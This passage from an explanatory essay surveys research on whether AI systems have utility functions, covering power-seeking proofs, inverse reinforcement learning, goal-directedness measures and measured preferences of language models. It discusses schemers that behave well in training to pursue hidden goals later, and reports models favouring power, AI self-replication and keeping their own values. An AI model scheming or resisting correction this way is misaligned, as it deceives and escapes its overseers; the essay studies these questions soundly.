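He later proved a weaker result, which the household robot can illustrate. For any program that gives the highest reward to being off, a second program can run the first with "off" and "kitchen" swapped, so that the kitchen gets the highest reward. If the instructions for the swap take 20 bits, the new function has at least about a millionth of the weight of the old one. As in his earlier proof with swapped states, the functions that favour staying on therefore have together at least about a millionth of the weight of those that favour shutdown.

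A millionth is far less than a majority. Turner thought the true share would be much larger, because many exchanges would work and each would add some weight. But he also acknowledged that functions that avoid power might be especially short in some programming languages. At first he claimed that the exchange would add the same length to a program in every environment. He then corrected this, because a program that searches for a suitable exchange needs a description of the environment, and the guaranteed share shrinks as that description grows. A critic of a similar argument estimated that even a very simple environment would require well over 100 bits, which would reduce the guaranteed share to less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

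The exchange also works in reverse, turning every function that ranks the kitchen highest into one that ranks being off highest, so shutdown is also guaranteed to be best in some share of draws. When the values are independent, that share depends only on the number of rooms, but when programs assign the values, program length can matter more. Suppose the only possible functions give 1 to one of the four states and 0 to the rest. If the program that gives 1 to "off" takes 10 bits and the program for each room takes 15, shutdown is best in about 91% of draws. If all four programs are equally long, it is best in 25%.

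In 2024 Turner stopped endorsing the post that contained this proof. He stood by its technical explanations but thought its speculation about AI was wrong.

Simplicity has a different effect on utility functions of the agent's own actions. In the example with two keys and ten steps, independent values produced presses that looked like coin tosses. A function written by a short random program would often produce regular sequences, such as ten presses of the same key, because these have the shortest descriptions. Turner expected that weighting such functions by simplicity would change the numbers but not his conclusion that they produce no instrumental convergence. The ten-step example supports him, since ten presses of the left key are as easy to describe as ten of the right, and the first left press shuts the agent down.

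## Inferring a utility function from observed behaviour

As the twitching robot showed, we can fit a utility function to any behaviour afterwards if the function may depend on anything, so the fit alone predicts nothing. Yet people often predict each other's behaviour well by attributing goals to one another. If somebody runs towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in, we expect them to get on. So some ways of fitting a goal to behaviour must be better than others.

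Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed a given policy was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. They suggested using the method to teach a machine a skill by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

### Which rewards fit a policy

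Suppose the reward depends only on the current state. The agent then gets the same immediate reward whatever it does, so only the next state matters to its choice. Let V be the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the observed policy. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it selects leads on average to next states with at least as high a V as any other action would. Songhwai Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives Ng and Russell's condition this way. In matrix form, it is

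(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the rewards of the states, and γ is the discount factor. P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and Pₐ contains the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R is V. The inequality has to hold for each state separately.

For example, suppose a robot can move between any two of five rooms in one step, and we see that it always goes to the kitchen and stays there. The condition then requires only that the kitchen's reward is at least as high as every other room's, so we learn nothing about how the other four compare.

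A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero. It fits every policy in every environment, and so does any other constant reward. The same problem arises in *A simple toy coherence theorem* if all final states have the same value.

Researchers therefore add a second criterion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, gives maximum-margin methods as one example, including Ng and Russell's. These methods look for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the kitchen gets 1 and the other rooms get −1. This criterion excludes the constant rewards, but it also implies, without evidence, that the robot values the other four rooms equally.

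More observations would help. If we locked the kitchen, the robot would go to its second-best room, and if we locked that too, it would go to its third-best. But we can infer this ranking only because we have assumed that the robot is good at maximizing its utility.

### Agents that may be irrational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward function into the observed policy.

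Suppose Anna uses a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee, and she always presses the button for tea. At least three pairs fit:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Ignore the rewards and press the button for tea |

In the first pair, Anna is rational and likes tea. In the second, she dislikes tea and reliably acts against her own preferences, and in the third she wants nothing. The first reward function is again Shah's construction, which assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does. The planner in the third pair also fits Anna's behaviour when combined with any other reward function, so her behaviour is compatible even with a strong desire for coffee.

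Watching her for longer doesn't rule out any of the three kinds of pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all three still fit.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on Anna's behalf. Suppose a machine has to choose her drink, and each drink's reward could be anything from −1 to 1. If it chooses tea when tea is worth −1 and coffee 1, its loss compared with the best choice is 2. If it tosses a coin, its average loss is at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

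### Why preferring simple explanations isn't enough

The second and third explanations of Anna's behaviour look contrived, so we might hope to exclude them by preferring simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the pair's Kolmogorov complexity. They showed that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits also gives us the policy, because we can apply the planner to the reward function. The policy's shortest description is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair.
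2. Given the policy, we can build each of the three contrived pairs with a few more instructions. For the third pair, we need only a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it.
3. So each contrived pair is nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and each of the first two steps adds 50. The contrived pairs then take at most 10,100 bits, however complicated the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short. We can also turn any pair into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from what they most want to avoid.

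Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most of us would accept as a description of a real person is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to include the exact size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so a description of somebody's biases depends partly on who is describing them. Psychologists have found that participants disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument.

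Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner also fails, because each contrived pair puts all the complexity into one and leaves the other trivial.

This is a serious problem for a machine meant to give people what they want. It is less serious for prediction, because every pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour produces the same policy and so the same predictions. For instance, the shortest description of a strong chess player's policy may well include a search for winning moves. A contrived pair can put the whole search into the planner and set the reward to zero, but it still predicts that the player will try to win.

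### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that we can't learn from behaviour alone. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If Anna chose tea over coffee on 80% of mornings, β times the difference in value between the two would be ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is positive, she must prefer tea, which rules out both the anti-rational Anna and the one who wants nothing. We still can't tell how much she prefers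 tea, because a strong preference with a low β would produce the same choices as a weak preference with a high β.

The assumption can also mislead us, since many human errors aren't random. Someone who tries to give up smoking and fails every day would appear to want to smoke. Some researchers therefore include particular biases in the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them together with the person's preferences.

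It may also help to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, which is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites for this hand. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident betting that he does have them.

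If Alice were a program, we could read its code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But this works only if we know that the variables mean what their names suggest. With a human Alice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would then be relying on many other assumptions about how people's wants affect their actions.

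### When a goal shortens the description

If we only want to predict behaviour, we can ask whether a goal gives a shorter description of the actions than a list does. Suppose the drinks machine now assigns tea and coffee to its left and right buttons at random each morning and shows the assignment on a screen. We record which button Anna presses on 100 mornings. A plain list of her presses takes 100 bits.

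If she gets tea every time, we can replace the list with "she presses the button for tea". If stating this goal takes 20 bits, we save 80, and we can also predict what she will do the next morning. If she always presses the left button, the goal is useless and "she presses left" is the better description. If she tosses a coin, probably no description is much shorter than the list. Shah's utility function wouldn't save anything in any of these cases, because we would have to copy her presses into it.

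The goal can be useful even if Anna makes mistakes. If she gets tea on 90 mornings, recording the exceptions takes about 47 bits, for a total of 67. With tea on 80 mornings, the total is 92 bits. With tea on 70, it is 108, so it is better to keep the list.

Fernandez suggested a similar test for the twitching robot, based on the shortest program that predicts it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed a version that can be calculated. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from physics and how it is built, and predicting it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For a falling stone, physics is simpler, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a program that plays Go well, as for Fernandez's chess program, "it wants to win" is the simpler description.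 A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues define a device as a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, and an agent as a goal together with a method for pursuing it fairly well. They start by assuming that a system is equally likely to be either. They then calculate M_d, the average probability that the possible devices assign to the observed actions, and M_g, the same average over the possible agents. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_g + M_d).

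They tested this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible agents had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually took a shortest route. The possible devices responded only to their own last move and to what was directly in front of them. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

| Behaviour | Devices | Agents |
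|---|---|---|
| Goes in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path to a balloon favours an agent over a device by about 940 to 1, and even the clumsy path favours an agent by about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach. For the path that changes target, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals. Agents with a single goal scored 92.14 on this path, worse than the devices.

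The method gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device only because it has to choose between two poor descriptions. A plain list of 100 moves in four possible directions would score 138.6, which is better than either description.

The results also depend on which goals are on the list. All four goals here are places to reach, so a traveller who enjoyed round trips would count as a device. A broader list would fix this, and Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version that includes every computable device and goal, with more weight on shorter ones. But one of those devices is a program that contains a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a small fixed length to its description, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could rewrite any pair. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that take a long time to run, though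 this could make everything look like an agent, because they don't count the time their agents spend planning. To compensate, they would count the length of each goal twice.

### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's choices. They took a utility function and, for each level of success that a policy could achieve, found the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. For a single decision, this gives the same formula as noisy rationality, with a different β for each level. They then picked the policy that best predicts the observed behaviour. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the average of

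ln(probability that this policy gives to the chosen action) − ln(1/number of possible actions),

added up over all decisions.

In their example, a mouse's cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for giving each direction a probability of 0.5, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

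Anna's choices have the same structure. If she gets tea on 80% of mornings, her MEG is also 0.19 nats per morning, or about 28 bits over 100 mornings. This matches what the goal saved us before we subtracted the 20 bits needed to state it. MEG doesn't subtract those 20 bits.

Doubling a utility function doesn't change the MEG, and a system that can't affect what the function depends on always has a MEG of zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could instead give the mouse that runs away a negative score. With either score, we can't tell whether it dislikes cheese or likes cheese and always does the wrong thing, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

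If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest MEG over a class of them, but we have to decide what these functions can depend on. If they can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The twitching robot would therefore be as goal-directed as possible with respect to its twitches, although its MEG with respect to a lamp it can't affect would be zero. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

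The measure was tested in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent's actions became more random. It also fell when the goal grew from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still acted optimally, because the agent could more easily reach it by accident. When other utility functions were allowed, the score stayed high as the goal grew, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted those in particular.

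A competent agent with a goal can therefore get a low score. The agent that only wants to avoid enormous gold spheres would score close to zero, since almost anything it does satisfies its goal. An agent with a high score may also have an unfamiliar goal. The household robot that goes to the library because a random draw gave the library the highest value is as goal-directed on this measure as one that goes there to make paperclips.

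MEG also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. If the cheese is always under a red lamp, "it wants to be near the lamp" predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well as "it wants cheese", until someone moves the lamp away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then go to different places. Computing MEG requires the ability to try out policies in the environment, and may not be feasible in large environments.

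### Random rewards against random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used random draws as a test. They asked how likely a policy is to result from drawing a reward function at random and finding the best policy for it, compared with drawing the policy itself at random:

G = P(policy, if we draw the rewards) / P(policy, if we draw the policy)

On the drinks machine with changing buttons, Anna has four deterministic policies: always tea, always coffee, always left and always right. A random draw picks each policy with probability 1/4. If we instead draw independent rewards for tea and coffee, she always chooses tea in half of the draws and always chooses coffee in the other half. "Always tea" therefore has a G of 2, and "always left" has a G of 0.

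Larger worlds have too many policies and reward functions to list. Xu and Rivera instead generated equal numbers of policies in both ways and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, then G = p/(1 − p). They also tried sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places. They regard these as simpler, and expect agents that maximise them to plan further ahead.

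Their first experiment used 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions, in which an agent could always stay where it was. They computed the best policy for half of them and picked a random policy for the rest. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that stayed put less often and kept more states within reach were more likely to come from a reward function, as they had expected from the work of Turner and colleagues. Combining several clues improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did no better than a weighted sum. None of these methods could reliably tell sparse rewards from ordinary ones.

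In less orderly worlds, where each action led to random states, there was almost nothing to detect. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions, and no optimal policy came up more than three times. Drawing a reward function in these worlds was nearly the same as drawing a policy, as it was for random values over sequences of key presses.

The household robot shows another limitation. It has two options at the start and three at the junction, which makes six deterministic policies, and three of these shut it down immediately. A random policy therefore shuts it down half the time and takes it to any given room one time in six. With random rewards and a patient robot, each of the four final states is best in a quarter of draws. Shutting down has a G of 0.5 and going to the library has a G of 1.5, although a robot that shuts down because it values being off is pursuing its goal just as well. Shutting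 down has the lower G because G measures how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal, and a robot can easily shut down by accident.

Xu and Rivera next used a simulated taxi with 500 states. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on ordinary ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But when they changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' score for that policy hardly changed. The classifiers seemed to respond mainly to how often the taxi stayed where it was. A post on the same project, *Measuring coherence and goal-directedness in RL policies*, reported that classifiers gave the expected answers on new test cases, but the paper describes its own tests of this kind as inconclusive.

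Their last experiment used the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. They trained copies of the model on mathematics problems, scoring either every token (a word or part of a word) or only one or ten tokens chosen at random from each text. Using the models' internal activity, a classifier could correctly order the three kinds of model by how many tokens had been scored, even for models trained on a different set of problems. It identified models trained with every token scored more than 70% of the time.

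Here the classifier detects how sparse the training signal was. Xu and Rivera suspect that sparse signals make models more goal-directed, but a measure of goal-directedness would have to establish this, among other things. They acknowledge that they could not check it independently, because nobody can yet say with confidence which of these models has goals.

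## The preferences of trained language models

A language model's utility function, if it has one, comes from training rather than a random draw. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly change those numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the network's score. The network first learns to predict text, then to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. We can try to predict which utility functions this process tends to produce, or measure the preferences of existing models.

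### Counting the goals that fit the training

Many predictions about what training will produce are counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For example, the goals compatible with our survival may be only a tiny fraction of all possible goals, in which case a superintelligence will probably have some other goal.

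*Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, discusses a more specific version. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it achieve some other goal later. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, since they have to make it do what the developers reward, whereas almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well. So there are "more" schemers that score well, and other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training makes it unlikely.

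Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope responded with a parody in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network that handles new examples correctly must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that has only memorised its training examples can give any output on new ones. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by the same reasoning networks should almost always memorise.

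Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁹⁶⁵⁶¹ functions get all 992 right. The share of these that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

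Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding a network for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks got almost all the training examples right but less than 53% of new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Many had internal settings close to those of the network found by ordinary training, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The principle gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities, as we saw with the courier's late parcels. If we treat every orientation of a die in space as equally likely, it should often come to rest on a corner. If we treat an event happening and not happening as the only two possibilities, and as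 equally likely, every event has a probability of 50%.

Belrose and Pope regard a goal as a summary of patterns in an AI's behaviour, so they treat behaviour as more basic than goals. Counting goals instead of behaviours would make sense if goals explained behaviour, as they would if the AI had a slot for its goal and separate machinery that pursued whatever was in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would build such a machine, because a network usually does better when all of its parts can specialise in the task.

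Belrose and Pope also argue that a system containing an explicit objective may not pursue it in any general way. Suppose a hospital's program generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect a longer search to turn up plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery, rather than plans to blackmail the administrators. The example is less clear than they suggest, since a hospital that never operates would avoid many lawsuits. But it does describe an optimiser whose chosen plan is worthless but involves no attempt to take over anything.

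Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting with weights

The most common reply to the parody is that it should count the possible settings of a network's internal numbers instead of the functions they compute. Training adjusts these numbers, and many different settings compute the same function. Simple functions correspond to more settings, because a network that computes one has more numbers that can take any value. If we count settings, we should therefore expect networks to learn addition. Defenders of the argument about goals can then restate it by counting settings too.

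If simpler goals are more likely to be drawn, the chance of drawing the intended goal depends on how complex it is compared with the alternatives. Suppose 1,000 goals would all produce a perfect training score, the developers intended only one of them, and each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability. If the intended goal takes 10 bits and each of the others takes 25, the intended goal is drawn 97% of the time. If each of the others takes 15 bits, that falls to 3%. In both cases, 99.9% of the goals are unintended. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real network, which would encode goals very differently from English.

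One commenter argued that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are equivalent. There are many more sentences of the form "the goal is aardvarks" or "the goal is abacuses" than copies of "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the machine's memory, is a shorter specification than one that names helpfulness. The commenter added that a capable schemer's goal doesn't have to fit the training examples, because for any goal the best plan is to give the right answers until training is over. This assumes the model can already deceive and plan far ahead.

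Another participant replied that this version depends entirely on the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The participant also cited a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this, although a vast number of strange rules also fit the new episodes.

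That experiment partly supports both sides. Training produced the wrong goal, and that goal was simple. A little more variety corrected it, but only because the researchers knew what to vary. Similarly, memorisation was a problem until researchers found ways to avoid it. They don't yet have equally well-tested methods for avoiding scheming.

We can't turn a count of possible goals into a probability without knowing how likely training is to produce each one. But rejecting the count doesn't show that training favours good goals. To find out whether it does, we need to look at trained models.

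### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. For each question, they labelled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter. They repeated each question 20 times per model, ten with the options in each order, and tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models.

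There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. Asking about all of them would take a lot of compute, so a program selected about 9,000, focusing on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had appeared in few questions so far.

Because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome x two numbers, a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

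P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both variances are 1 and the means are one unit apart, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. If the means are two units apart, it does so 92% of the time. A computer adjusts the 1,000 numbers until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

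The real test is whether these numbers also predict the model's choices between pairs that weren't used in the fitting. For GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, they did so with 92.0% accuracy. For an artificial model that answered A or B at random, the accuracy was 50.3%. GPT-4o was also much more decisive. On average it gave 90.3% of its 20 answers to the outcome it chose more often, compared with 58.7% for the random model. (Even a fair coin tossed 20 times gives one side an average of about 11.8 tosses.)

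Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also had more consistent preferences, with a correlation of about 0.76 between MMLU score and how well a utility function fitted the model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, 25% would.

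These results could have come out differently, even though Shah's construction shows that some utility function fits any behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes before asking the questions, so a kayak had to have the same utility whether the alternative was a horse or a coffee mug. The random model shows how badly the fit can fail. Economists can likewise learn something from shoppers' choices among baskets of goods because the baskets are fixed.

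Expected utility requires more than a ranking, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for each lottery with the average utility of its possible results. The gap was smaller for more capable models, and its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.87. It also shrank when the models had to work out the probabilities for themselves, as in questions about a coming election.

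None of this shows that a model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A program that had only learned what people consider good could rank a cure for cancer above a coffee mug with perfect consistency. A simple linear calculation on the internal activity of a model with 70 billion parameters predicted its utilities almost as well as the fitted function did, which suggests that the model represents something like a ranking internally. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This links the ranking to the models' other answers, but the test didn't measure whether they would act on it.

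### What the models preferred

The more capable models also had similar utilities. Two utility functions that gave each of the 500 outcomes an independent random value would typically have a correlation of about 0.045 in either direction, so trained models are very different from independent draws from the space. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learn from overlapping collections of text. Most models' preferences over 150 US policy proposals also fell within a small region of the range occupied by American politicians.

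Some of the shared preferences are still unwelcome. Mazeika and colleagues compared how much a model values lives in different countries by asking about different numbers of lives in each and fitting a curve of the form a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

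The ratios need careful reading because a logarithmic curve can turn a small difference in utility into a large exchange rate. Suppose two countries have the same a, but b is 0.23 higher for one of them. If a is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about 1.26 lives in the other. If a is 0.1, the model hardly distinguishes between saving a few people and saving many, and the same difference in b makes one life in the favoured country worth about ten in the other.

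Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the goals that instrumental convergence predicts. They rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and compared the ratings with the models' utilities. Most models moderately favoured power that didn't involve coercion, whatever their capability. More capable models tended to dislike coercive power (the correlation between MMLU score and preference for it was −0.64), though some still favoured it. The models also moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied.

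A model might want power as a means to something else or for its own sake. To test whether models value some things as means, the researchers described 20 small situations with known probabilities. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used implausible probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

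Mazeika and colleagues tested for self-preservation by asking models to evaluate a future in which one of their own preferences had reversed. More capable models opposed reversals of preferences that mattered a lot to them more strongly. Gallow's random agents also tended to keep their desires, but only because this left them with more options. A language model might have learned the same attitude from human writing, since people rarely want their deepest values reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

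Further training can change a model's preferences quite easily. In one study, researchers simulated a citizens' assembly, using a language model to play people with backgrounds taken from US census data. They then trained a model with eight billion parameters to match the assembly's choices, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The distribution of utility functions that training produces therefore depends partly on what developers train for.

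### Answers that change with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the forced choices had created some of these preferences. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in the 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option. When the scale had five points, with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

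Mazeika and colleagues' results are evidence against one possible explanation, that GPT-4o is indifferent and had to invent a preference because it couldn't say so. When GPT-4o seemed indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it always answered A, whichever option A was. It stopped doing this when they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns this habit into an even split, so indifference of this kind wouldn't produce a ranking of countries.

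Another explanation is that GPT-4o has learned to treat lives as equal when it can say so, and that other associations affect its answer when it can't. No single utility function over numbers of lives fits both sets of answers, since the middle option implies equal values and the forced choices imply unequal ones. We could restore consistency by treating "favouring a country when neutrality was possible" as a separate outcome, as we did for Maurice. For prediction, it matters more whether the model will have a neutral option. An AI that has to rank patients may behave more like GPT-4o on the four-point scale, and one that can decline may behave more like GPT-4o on the five-point scale.

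Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in different countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

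Mazeika and colleagues' own checks had given a more reassuring result. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, changed the labels of the options and placed the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. However, they kept the forced choice throughout, which Khan and colleagues changed.

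Even when utilities correlate highly across 500 outcomes, the order of two close outcomes can often change with the wording. Suppose the true utilities have a variance of 1, and each wording shifts every outcome by an independent random amount with a variance of 0.05. The correlation between two wordings is then about 0.95, but two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.1 swap places in about 38% of wordings. We can therefore be much more confident that a model prefers a mug to an asteroid strike than that it prefers lives in one country to lives in another. Khan and colleagues don't claim that measuring a model's values is fundamentally invalid.

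The prompt can also assign the model a different character. Mazeika and colleagues had the same model answer questions as various politicians, and its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The utility function they measured for each model is that of its default character, which a user can replace with one sentence.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

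A paperclip maximiser has to pursue its goal through a long series of actions, which takes much longer than choosing a letter. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether, when language models reason and act for longer, they fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time.

They separated the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

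error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose a machine should make 100 paperclips. If it makes 90 every time, its average squared error is 100, all of it from bias. If it makes 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the error is again 100, but all of it comes from variance. If it makes 80 or 100 with equal probability, bias and variance each contribute 100 to an error of 200. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these three cases.

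Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, repairing software, and questions about an AI's attitude to risks such as shutdown. In all of them, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Hägele and colleagues split repeated attempts at the same question at the median length. The longer attempts were considerably more inconsistent than the shorter ones, although about as many of them were correct. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, which matters because harder questions take longer.

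Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of error that came from variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. This is about as close as an experiment can get to training a network to pursue one goal. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, apparently because the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

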